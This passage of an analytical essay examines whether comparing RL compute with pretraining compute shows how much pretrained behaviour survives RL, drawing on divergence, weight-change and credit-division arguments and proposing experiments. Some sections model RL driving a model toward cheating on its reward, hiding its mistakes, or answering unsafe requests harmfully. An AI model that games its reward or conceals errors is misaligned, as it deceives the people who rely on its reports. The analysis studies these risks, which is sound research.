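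That small average corresponds to a large effect. Wang and colleagues had one model write the opening and the other continue from it, switching models two tokens after the first blank line. Alone, the base model solved 41.7% of the problems and the RL model solved 75.1%. The base model solved 77.7% when it continued from the RL model's opening, and the RL model solved 43.7% when it continued from the base model's. In this case, nearly all of RL's gain in accuracy depended on how the response started.

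Most of the divergence could lie after the opening despite the peak there, since even 0.001 bits at each of 9,400 positions would total 9.4 bits. The swap is better evidence that the opening matters, but only for accuracy on mathematics. The opening's effect may also be unusually strong in these models. Olmo-3-7B's later pretraining data included synthetic reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay", and Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They applied RL without supervised fine-tuning, and a longer training pipeline might spread its changes more evenly.

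### What divergence on mathematics shows about values

A divergence measured on mathematics problems shows how differently two models do mathematics. Such problems rarely include requests for dangerous help or chances to hide a mistake. RL could leave the two models almost identical on algebra and far apart when someone asks for help with a crime, or the reverse.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much can depend on a small change in wording. They gave the base Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and supplied the start of its response. It answered harmfully 42.4% of the time when the response started with "Okay" and a comma, but 0.2% of the time when a full stop and a blank line came before "Okay". If RL raised the probability of either opening on unsafe requests from 0.14 to 0.65, the divergence at the opening would be about 1 bit. But through that opening alone, the model would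 answer about 28% of unsafe requests harmfully with the first opening and 0.1% with the second, so the divergence doesn't measure whether the change was good.

Large changes in behaviour also need surprisingly little divergence. Suppose a base model hides a mistake 1% of the time and RL raises this to 90%. The smallest divergence that allows this is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.99}\approx 5.5 \text{ bits per answer.}$$

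Over a 100-token answer, pretraining's distance is 1,360 bits, about 250 times as much. The same formula gives a minimum of 1.4 bits per answer for the rise in R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The actual divergence was presumably much larger, because RL also changed how the model wrote, but the improvement in accuracy didn't require the extra divergence.

There is a good case that divergence predicts retention, at least for abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with RL and some with supervised fine-tuning. They measured how much each copy had lost on unrelated benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming. The RL models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while fine-tuned models with the same score on the new task lost a good deal. Divergence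 from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted the loss for both methods, and a simple curve accounted for 71% of the variation. In a small image-recognition network, where they could run many more experiments, the curve accounted for 96%.

Two further tests with that small network suggest that forgetting depends more on the divergence than on the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the correct answers that stayed closest to the original model, it forgot even less than with RL. When they fine-tuned it on an RL model's outputs, it forgot about as much as the RL model had. They attribute RL's advantage to training a model on its own outputs, which can only reinforce behaviour the model already shows fairly often.

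Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Adding a penalty on divergence made little difference in most of their runs, and they too attribute RL's advantage to the model training on its own outputs. In a simulation, however, this advantage depended on the starting model. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves, and trained a model with each method until it had learned the new task equally well. When the model was a single bell curve, its overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.70 with RL and by 0.64 with fine-tuning. When the model had a separate curve for each, RL left the old one largely intact, while fine-tuning reduced the overlap by 0.12. They argue that real language models are more like the second case. That is plausible, but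 neither group tested a model with close to the amount of RL that developers now use.

Forgetting is also narrower than retention as used here. It means getting worse at something, but a model can keep every ability and still become less inclined to admit mistakes. Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring values by including two safety datasets among their unrelated tasks. However, they reported the average drop over all of these tasks, which could hide a large drop on the safety datasets. Direct tests of a model's values after RL would be better evidence.

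### The size of a change in weights

Distance in weights doesn't depend on a choice of prompts, so it might seem a firmer measure than distance in output probabilities. The simplest version is the norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. This distance is the same in both directions, and going from one set of weights to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

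But equal distances in weights can have very different effects on outputs. For a small change Δ in the weights θ,

$$D(p_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,p_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\mathsf T}F\,\Delta,$$

where the divergence is now in natural units and the matrix F (the Fisher information) shows how strongly the outputs respond to a change in each direction. Suppose a network has only two weights, and its outputs are very sensitive to one (100 in F) and hardly sensitive to the other (0.01). Moving either weight by 0.1 gives the same norm, but the divergence is 10,000 times as large for the sensitive weight.

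Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used this relation to explain why RL changes weights so little. If one RL step changes the outputs by at most K, and F is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then the norm of the step is at most √(2K/μ). A step that changes the outputs only slightly therefore changes the weights only slightly, unless it uses directions that hardly affect the outputs. They also found that RL tends to avoid the weights that matter most to a model's main computations, while supervised fine-tuning changes them. The same distance in weights may therefore mean something different for the two methods. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change didn't consistently predict forgetting.

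How far RL moves a model also depends on where the model starts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, gave identical RL to models that had been through different versions of supervised fine-tuning. Models whose fine-tuning had favoured text they were likely to write themselves moved less in weight space during RL and finished with higher scores. On one set of logic puzzles, they scored up to 38.3% after RL, against 13.1% for models with standard fine-tuning. If distance measured RL's influence, RL would have had less influence on the models that finished with higher scores.

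### The share of weights that change

Some researchers count how many weights RL changes instead of measuring how far they move. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after RL. They treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 86% of the base model's weights were unchanged.

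The share of weights changed is useless as a measure of how much pretraining did. Pretraining changes essentially every weight, so R1-Zero's ratio would be 100% to 14%, or about 7 to 1. But a random weight almost never ends up exactly where it began, so the share would be nearly 100% after a day of pretraining as well as after three months.

RL's share depends on the threshold. For two of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the choice of threshold even changes which one appears to have moved more.

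| Model after RL | Weights changed by more than 0.00000001 | Weights changed by more than 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral, 7 billion weights) | 47.6% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math (7 billion weights) | 31.9% | 31.5% |

With the stricter definition of "unchanged", RL moved more of Math-Shepherd's weights than DeepSeek-Math's. With the looser one, it moved fewer.

Zhu and colleagues explain why no fixed threshold works well. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer than three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. A tiny weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged under the looser threshold. Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged only if the stored number is identical. By this test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8%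 after supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast between the methods remains.

However, bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). At R1-Zero's learning rate, a weight of 0.5 would need about 650 full-sized steps in the same direction before its stored value changed, and a weight of 0.01 would need about 13. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy in which small steps accumulate, but the published model contains only the rounded weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Other researchers found that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout, but the model doesn't improve. The share of changed weights therefore depends partly on the number format.

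The share of weights that RL changes carries some information about the amount of training when the base model and number format are fixed. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL versions of one 1.5-billion-weight model. Three trained on mathematics or code alone had 46% to 55% of their weights changed, while two from a longer run on a wider mix of tasks had 62% to 64%. But comparisons between different base models are misleading. Mukherjee and colleagues note that R1-Zero had more than 20 times as many steps as Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, yet RL changed 14% of R1-Zero's weights and 23% of Eurus-2-7B-PRIME's.

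The rank of the change in weights counts the independent directions in which a layer's weights moved. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it was more than 99% of the maximum for four RL models, even though the change was small when measured by the number of weights that moved. But rank counts a tiny movement in some direction as much as a large one. In the final layer of Olmo-3-7B that Wang and colleagues analysed, two directions accounted for 55.9% of the squared norm of RL's change, and they were related to openings such as "Okay".

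Researchers also disagree about where the changes fall. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed a similar share of weights in nearly every layer, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of RL's changes are in the middle layers. Both used the threshold of 0.00001, so the disagreement more likely comes from the different models they examined than from the test. An average over the whole network hides differences between layers, just as an average over a response hides what happens at its start.

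### Why distance from random weights means little

Even with a perfect measure of how far RL moves the weights, the ratio would need a matching measure for pretraining. The obvious one is the distance from the random starting weights to the base model. But many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so this distance can differ between base models that behave identically.

Take a layer with two units, the small processors that make up a network. One has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the other has an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 4. The next layer adds up what they send, so swapping the two units changes nothing about the output. But all four weights in the list are now different, and the distance between the two versions is

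$$\sqrt{(1-5)^2+(5-1)^2+(2-4)^2+(4-2)^2}=\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3.$$

A layer with thousands of units has an enormous number of equivalent orderings. Reordering the units of the random starting network would change its distance from the finished base model but leave its behavior the same. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out also changes the distance without changing the function.

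Measuring pretraining's distance from its actual starting weights gives a definite number for one run, and a defender could justify this choice by saying that training doesn't shuffle units. But the number still combines changes that affect what the network does with changes that don't. This is less of a problem for RL's distance from the base model, because RL starts from the base model's arrangement of units and moves the weights only slightly.

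Zhu and colleagues showed that RL can change different weights in two base models that behave identically. They rotated some of the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and, in one of those layers, also reordered the attention heads (parts that work side by side), without changing the network's function. They then ran RL on both the original and the altered model. In the untouched layers, RL changed many of the same weights in both runs, but in the altered layers the overlap fell to the level expected by chance.

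### What distance can measure

Distance from the base model is a more direct measure of retention than compute. If the KL divergence on a set of prompts is zero, the RL model assigns the same probabilities as its base and has retained all of the base's behaviour on those prompts, however much compute RL used. Divergence can also rank RL runs by how much they changed behaviour, if the base model, prompts and direction of the KL formula are the same for each run.

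Divergence still doesn't show whether a change is humanlike. Selecting one of 1,024 equally likely characters, as in the earlier example, can take up to 10 bits of divergence over a whole conversation, even though the character comes straight from human text. A model that picks up one inhuman habit could diverge less than that. Low divergence from the base model is therefore good evidence that the human prior survives on the prompts tested, but high divergence is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

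The ratio also needs a term for pretraining, and none of the candidates works. The 13.6 bits depend on the vocabulary and the direction of the formula, the last term of the identity depends on what RL did afterwards, and the distance from random weights depends on arbitrary choices such as the order of units. A more useful comparison for RL's divergence might be the divergence, on the same prompts, between two characters the base model can already play, such as a careful accountant and a careless one. If RL's divergence were much smaller, we could reasonably call the change small by human standards. This ratio of two divergences wouldn't include the amount of pretraining.

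## Dividing credit when RL acts on what pretraining built

RL reinforces outputs that the model already produces, so the effect of a given amount of RL depends on what pretraining made likely. Statisticians call this an interaction. It makes the two contributions hard to separate, and unless we can separate them, we can't say that pretraining is responsible for, say, 90% of a finished model's behaviour, even if we could measure both perfectly in the same units.

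### How pretraining enters each RL update

Consider a model that chooses among a few options, such as three ways of answering a request. It has a score θ for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

If option i earns the reward r_i, the average reward J is the sum of each option's probability times its reward. RL changes each score in proportion to how much J would rise if that score rose a little. Raising one score makes its option likelier and every other option less likely, and the net effect on J is

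$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The bracketed term is the option's advantage over the average reward. The factor in front is the option's current probability, which at the start of RL is the probability it had after earlier training.

Suppose options A and B both solve a task and earn 1, while C fails and earns 0. After pretraining, the model picks A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%, so the average reward is 0.3. RL changes each option's score θ in proportion to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.21 for C. A gains twice as much as B, although both earn the same reward, and its lead grows with the next update. The sum of the scores and the difference between $e^{-\theta_A}$ and $e^{-\theta_B}$ stay constant during this training, so we can calculate exactly how the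 lead grows.

| Success rate (A or B) | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|
| 30% (start of RL) | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 14 to 1 |

If pretraining had left B at 20% and A at 10%, the same rewards would have produced a ratio of 14 to 1 in favour of B. RL accounted for the whole increase in the ratio from 2 to 14, but pretraining determined whether it favoured A or B.

Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before RL shapes its values afterwards, simulated this kind of update. When two options were equally rewarded and started out equally likely, chance decided between them, because each update used a limited sample of attempts and whichever option came up more often early on tended to pull ahead. Runs from the same starting point ended far apart, especially with small batches and a high learning rate.

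In another simulation, the options were motives instead of actions. An aligned motive and a misaligned one led to success on the training tasks equally often, but only the aligned one also did so in new situations. Three runs started with different mixtures of the two motives, and their success rates were indistinguishable throughout training. Only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well in the new situations.

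The starting point matters less when the rewards differ. Geodesic supposed that a model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while cheating always earns the reward. If the model starts out making an honest attempt 20% of the time and cheating 2% of the time, and otherwise earns nothing, the average reward is 0.18. The update is then 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124 for honest work and 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016 for cheating. Honest work grows faster because it is more common. But once the model works honestly 97% of the time and cheats 3% of the time, the average reward is 0.806, which is more than the 0.8 that honest work earns, so honest work becomes less frequent and cheating more frequent. In the simulations, a low starting probability of cheating delayed the switch to cheating, but it always happened with enough further training.

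In this toy model, the influence of pretraining lasts indefinitely where the options earn equal reward, and wears off where an option other than the one pretraining favoured earns more. Geodesic stresses that such models don't prove that language models behave the same way. A real network doesn't store a separate score for each option, and training it on one task changes its behaviour on others.

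### Bricks, mortar and causal responsibility

Biologists have long argued about a similar problem, how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, compared it to building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can divide the credit by counting how many each one laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show how much of the wall each man built, even though the volumes share a unit, have a true zero and can be meaningfully added.

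Lewontin criticized the analysis of variance, a technique that splits the variation in a population into parts belonging to each factor. Suppose one variety of a plant grows to 60 cm in dry soil and 100 cm in wet soil, while another grows to 60 cm in both. Variety then makes no difference to height in dry fields but a 40 cm difference in wet ones. The share of variation that belongs to variety therefore depends on how many fields are wet, and it doesn't show what would happen if the farmer irrigated the dry ones. Variance shares from experiments on models have the same limitation.

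Credit is even harder to divide for a single plant. A plant of the first variety in wet soil is 40 cm taller than it would have been with either the other variety or dry soil. All 40 cm depend on both the variety and the water, so neither has its own share. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes it as widely accepted that crediting genes or environment makes no sense in a single case, although one of them may account for more of the variation across a population. In a related paper, Northcott argues that the analysis of variance is a poor tool even for measuring the relative strength of causes. The argument about the ratio of pretraining to RL is usually about a single case, one finished model.

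In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober separated the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of which one made more difference. If gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, both questions have answers, because each force contributes the same acceleration that it would produce alone. For mortar and bricks, only the question about difference has an answer, and only after someone specifies what would have happened otherwise.

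Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between observed effects and measurable factors. We can observe that one variety outgrows another without knowing which genes are responsible, and finding that out takes further research. The objection applies to language models too. "Pretraining" names a stage of training, while the measurable factors are things like the number of tokens or the proportion of mathematics in the corpus. Even a sound division of credit between pretraining and RL wouldn't show which of these factors deserved pretraining's share.

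### Three ways to divide one score

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. An untrained model scores 0 on some test. Pretraining alone raises the score to 40. RL alone leaves it at 0, because a network that emits random tokens never earns a reward. Both together raise it to 70.

| Method | Pretraining's credit | RL's credit | RL ÷ pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
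| Removing each stage | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Shapley value | 55 | 15 | 0.27 |

If credit follows the order of training, pretraining gets 40 points for taking the score from 0 to 40, and RL gets 30 for taking it from 40 to 70. If credit instead depends on how far the final score would drop without each stage, RL still gets 30, but pretraining gets 70. These add up to 100 points, although the final score is only 70.

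The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide a coalition's winnings. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. When pretraining comes first, it adds 40 and RL adds 30. When RL comes first, it adds 0 and pretraining adds 70. The averages are 55 for pretraining and 15 for RL. Shapley values always sum to the total, while contributions measured by the removal method may not. But half of each average comes from an order of training that no developer would use.

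All 30 points that RL adds come from its interaction with pretraining, since RL alone achieves nothing. If we credit each stage with the gain it adds in the order of training, RL gets all 30 points. If we credit each stage with what would be lost by removing it, the 30 points count toward both stages. The Shapley value splits them equally. Each rule is reasonable, and the data don't determine which one to use.

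The ratio of 0.75 is a fair measure of what RL added to this base model, since RL always comes after pretraining. But the 30 points can't be credited to RL alone, because the same RL might add only 5 points to a weaker base model.

Changing the scale sometimes removes an interaction. If the four scores were 10, 20, 20 and 40, each stage would double the score, and the two effects would add on a logarithmic scale. No change of scale works for the example above. RL alone has no effect there, so for the effects to add, 40 and 70 would have to be the same score on the new scale.

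Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, created an extreme case by training small networks to find the parity of 50 bits, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A quarter of the pretraining examples worked through the bits one at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. After about 10 million examples, the networks still did no better than guessing when they always chose the most likely next token. RL then raised their accuracy to 100% almost immediately. If each stage of training is credited with the gain made during it, RL gets credit for the whole gain.

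Yet the networks had already learned the step-by-step method in pretraining. When they sampled their answers instead of always taking the most likely token, they used the method a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise, so they were right 62.5% of the time. RL mainly made them use the method every time. When three quarters of the pretraining examples showed the steps, pretraining alone reached 100% accuracy, which left RL nothing to add. Changing the pretraining text can therefore change RL's share of the credit from all to none.

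### More pretraining makes RL worth more

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in language models. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy with RL on mathematics problems until it stopped improving. The copy saved after 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, before RL and about 18% after it. For copies saved from about 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

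Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some RL runs improved a great deal while others, which differed only in their random seed, hardly improved. The companion blog post, also called *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the researchers ran four seeds on these early copies and reported the best one. A good seed and a bad one had nearly identical rewards during training and diverged only on new problems. Their ratios of RL to pretraining were essentially the same, so the ratio couldn't have predicted which run would succeed.

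Bansal and colleagues also tested what makes RL more effective on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. One new model had 4 billion weights instead of 1 billion and was trained on the same text, which takes roughly four times the pretraining compute. It scored higher than the small model but gained no more from RL. Another new model kept 1 billion weights and was trained on an additional 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning, which takes only a fifth more compute. It gained much more from RL. The compute ratio would therefore have wrongly predicted which model's gain from RL would change more.

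The effect of RL also depends on any training that comes between it and pretraining. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a base model, the model became more likely to solve a problem both in one attempt and at least once in 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL still improved single-attempt success but slightly reduced the chance of at least one success in 32. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those and explored less.

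Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fitted a formula to this dependence. They used chess because they could control the training data and check every move. They pretrained models of different sizes on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted

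$$R = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens, L the pretraining loss and C_RL the compute spent on RL. The function f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of RL, C_ref, and the function g gives the points gained each time RL compute grows tenfold. The value of g rose with the amount of pretraining text, and its correlation with the logarithm of T was 0.84.

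The formula has no term for RL alone, since it multiplies the RL compute by g, which depends on pretraining. The ratio of pretraining tokens to RL compute can't determine the score either. If a developer uses ten times as much of both, the ratio stays the same, but the loss falls, the rate of return rises and the RL compute grows, all of which raise the predicted score.

Shen and colleagues found that, within the range they tested, pretraining quality predicted a model's final score better after more RL. They ranked their models by pretraining loss and by score on chess puzzles after RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 with a small amount of RL and 0.99 with 10,000 times as much. They warn that the fit is local and breaks down when strong models approach a perfect score. They found a similar pattern in mathematics with a language model of 1 billion weights, using 14 copies pretrained on between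 10 and 200 billion tokens. Whether a model's values would follow the same pattern is an open question, but these results give no sign that RL's influence grows only at the expense of pretraining's.

### Starting probability and its limits

If each update is proportional to an option's current probability, RL should struggle with behaviour that pretraining left very unlikely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing one exact movie quote. Before RL, the researchers left some models unchanged, trained others on the quote to make it more likely, and trained others against it.

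| Model | Probability of the quote before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, trained on the quote | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, trained on the quote | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unchanged | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0.00% | 0.00% |

All four models trained against the quote also started at 0% and stayed there. The drop between starting rates of 3.52% and 0.48% is steep, partly because a model learns nothing from a group of 16 attempts that contains no success. A model with a success rate of 3.52% succeeds at least once in 44% of groups, while one with a rate of 0.48% does so in only 7%. These are different models with different numbers of weights, though, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the starting probability.

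A reward that gives partial credit can make up for a low starting success rate. When Clay and colleagues rewarded partial matches, scored by how few character edits would turn the output into the quote, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. On one problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.92%. A reward for the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, and a reward for each correct step raised it to 92.2%. The step-by-step reward required a scorer built around the five steps of that particular solution, which would be hard to do for thousands of problems. Still, the result shows that RL's effect on the same starting model and task can be small or large, depending on how finely the scorer grades.

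Even among behaviours that a pretrained model already shows often, RL doesn't always favour the most frequent one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with a recognisable format, such as solutions written as code or as ordinary prose. RL on word problems quickly made each model settle on the format of one dataset. In one model, 62% of answers initially followed the format of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed that of TinyGSM, but after RL nearly all of them followed TinyGSM's.

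The softmax update can explain this, because it multiplies each format's probability by its advantage, which is its average reward minus the overall average. Suppose the common format is right 10% of the time, the rarer one 30%, and the remaining answers never. The overall average reward is 0.146. The common format is below average, so its score falls by 0.62 × 0.046 = 0.029, while the rarer format's score rises by 0.28 × 0.154 = 0.043.

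Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining mixture. The new model started RL with a similar split between the formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but this time RL settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and final accuracy was lower. The extra data changed the outcome in a way that the starting split and accuracy can't easily explain, so measuring the base model's starting probabilities is not enough to capture what pretraining contributed.

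Model size also affected which format the models settled on. With the same mixture of data, models with 150 million weights settled on TinyGSM's code, while models with 1 billion weights settled on prose, their least common format at the start.

Some RL doesn't build on pretraining at all, as with the networks that learned chess, shogi and Go from random weights. Marks and colleagues point out that whatever goal-directedness such a network has can't come from human characters, since it never learned any. In chess, an untrained network might score 0, RL alone 100, pretraining on human games alone 60, and both together 100. If credit is assigned by order of training, with pretraining first, RL gets 0.67 times as much as pretraining. The Shapley value gives RL 2.3 times as much. If credit is the drop in score when a stage is removed, pretraining gets none, so the ratio has no finite value.

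The chess-puzzle results that Marks and colleagues cite are an intermediate case, in which small pretrained models seemed to gain abilities that their base models lacked. Shen and colleagues saw something similar within their RL runs. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. RL's dependence on pretraining varies between puzzles even within one model, so there is no single degree of dependence to correct for.

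### The growth-rate reply

A ratio of RL to pretraining is not necessarily meaningless just because RL's effect already contains pretraining's. Growth rates also divide a quantity by something it depends on. If 1,000 euros in a savings account earn 50 euros of interest in a year, the interest depends entirely on the principal, but the 5% growth rate is still meaningful. Biologists likewise divide the births in a population by its size, although there would be no births without the population.

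A growth rate is useful when it stays the same for different starting amounts. An account that turns 1,000 euros into 1,050 in a year would turn 2,000 into 2,100, so the rate predicts the interest on other deposits. The ratio of final to starting probability in Clay's experiment was not stable across models. RL multiplied the probability of the quote by 28 in unchanged Qwen2-7B, by 21 in Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.3 in Qwen2-1.5B. Even a stable growth rate wouldn't divide credit. Of the 1,050 euros, 50 are interest, but that doesn't make the bank responsible for 4.8% of the money and the depositor for the rest, because the interest depended on both the deposit and the bank's rate.

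A compute ratio is similarly well formed when the question is how to divide a budget. Suppose that near the current budget, ten times more pretraining compute is worth a points on some test and ten times more RL compute is worth b points. Moving a little compute from pretraining to RL gains in proportion to b/C_RL and loses in proportion to a/C_pre. The best split is where these are equal:

$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{b}{a}, \qquad \text{so RL's share is } \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

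If a is 9 and b is 1, RL should get 10% of the compute. If further pretraining becomes less useful and a falls to 3, RL should get 25%. This simple version ignores the effect of pretraining on RL's rate of return. Shen and colleagues include that effect and found that the best RL share rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for models with 20 million weights. When they extrapolated their formula to larger budgets and increased model size along with the budget, the best share rose from about 20% for 50 million weights to 28% for 680 million.

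These shares depend on what the developer wants to improve. RL barely improved the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining was often the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues counted FLOPs because time on the chips also depends on how efficiently each stage uses them. A company that pays by the hour could reasonably count hours instead and get a different best share. Both shares show only the point where another unit of compute is equally useful in either stage, not how much of the finished model comes from RL.

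### Whether retention works like growth

For retention to resemble a growth rate, RL would have to change what pretraining left at some predictable rate. There is an idealised case where it does, which relies on the usual penalty for straying from a reference model. Clay and colleagues write the objective as the reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the reference. If training reaches the optimum of that objective, the odds between any two responses a and b are

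$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/c}.$$

RL takes the odds of one response over another that it inherits from pretraining and multiplies them by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. The logarithms of the two contributions add, like the two forces on Sober's particle, so in this case we can legitimately divide one logarithm by the other.

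Suppose a base model admits a mistake 99 times for every time it hides one, and the scorer prefers answers that hide mistakes. Pretraining's contribution is ln 99, or 4.6, in favour of admitting them. If the reward difference divided by c is 3, the ratio of RL's contribution to pretraining's is 0.65, and the model ends up hiding mistakes 17% of the time. If it is 7, the ratio is 1.5 and the model hides them 92% of the time. RL overtakes pretraining when the ratio passes one, which is exactly when hiding becomes more likely than admitting. The calculation doesn't use the compute spent on either stage.

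However, each pair of responses has its own such point. If the scorer gives the same score to two ways of being polite, RL leaves the odds between them where pretraining set them. Under the plain softmax update, without a penalty, those odds drifted from 2 to 1 up to 14 to 1. Retention in one model can therefore be complete for manners and close to zero for admitting mistakes.

The amount of RL matters again when developers periodically replace the reference with a more recent copy of the model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Each replacement makes the current odds the new starting point, so the effects of successive rounds compound. If every round adds 0.1 to the log odds of hiding mistakes, RL cancels the base model's preference for honesty after about 46 rounds. If every round adds 0.01, that takes about 460 rounds, and if the scorer is indifferent, it never happens. In this mathematical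 model, the pessimists are right that more RL leaves less of the human prior, for any behaviour that the reward opposes. But how quickly this happens depends on how strongly the reward opposes the behaviour, which a ratio of FLOPs doesn't measure.

Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that the penalty matters in practice. They ran RL twice on the same small model and the same problems, raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.01 in the second run. Almost all answers ended up in one format under the weaker penalty, while some answers in ordinary prose survived under the stronger one, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt. The difference in retention therefore came from a setting that most versions of the ratio argument leave out. Formats are very different from values, but pretraining supplied them and RL could have erased them.

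The formula also assumes that every response to every prompt is independent of the others. Real networks constantly violate this assumption, as the insecure-code experiments showed. Predicting retention from reward differences would require knowing how a reward in one situation changes the odds of each response in all the others. That depends on which behaviours the network associates with one another, and it learned most of those associations in pretraining.

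## Experiments that can replace the ratio

Researchers can measure how much of the human prior survives RL by training models and testing them. They can't calculate it from a scorer's rewards, because they can't yet read from a network's weights which behaviours it links together. Two experimental designs measure it without dividing an amount of RL by an amount of pretraining. In a dose experiment, researchers apply increasing amounts of a single RL recipe to one base model. In a crossed experiment, they apply each of several recipes to each of several base models. The closest published studies are mostly small, and some use supervised fine-tuning instead of RL.

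### The dose experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether RL on programming tasks makes a model less honest. They write 500 test conversations in which the assistant's program has failed and the user asks whether it works. The score is the percentage of answers that admit the failure.

Researchers first give an honesty test to the base model. A base model only continues text, so they put a few sample dialogues before each question to get an answer in the assistant's voice. They then start RL, save a copy of the model after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and give every copy the same test with the same sample dialogues. Suppose the base model scores 80 and the copies score 80, 78, 70 and 35. The honesty score fell slowly at first and reached half its starting value somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

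With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between 80 and 78 could be due to chance. Runs that differ only in their random seed can also end with different scores, so the researchers should repeat the whole series with several seeds.

The scorer, the prompts and the penalty for diverging from the reference model should also stay the same throughout. The learning rate needs more care because many recipes lower it towards the planned end of a run, so a copy saved 1,000 steps into a longer run can differ from the final model of a 1,000-step run. Either kind of copy can be used to plot a dose curve, but the two shouldn't be mixed on the same curve.

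### The crossed experiment

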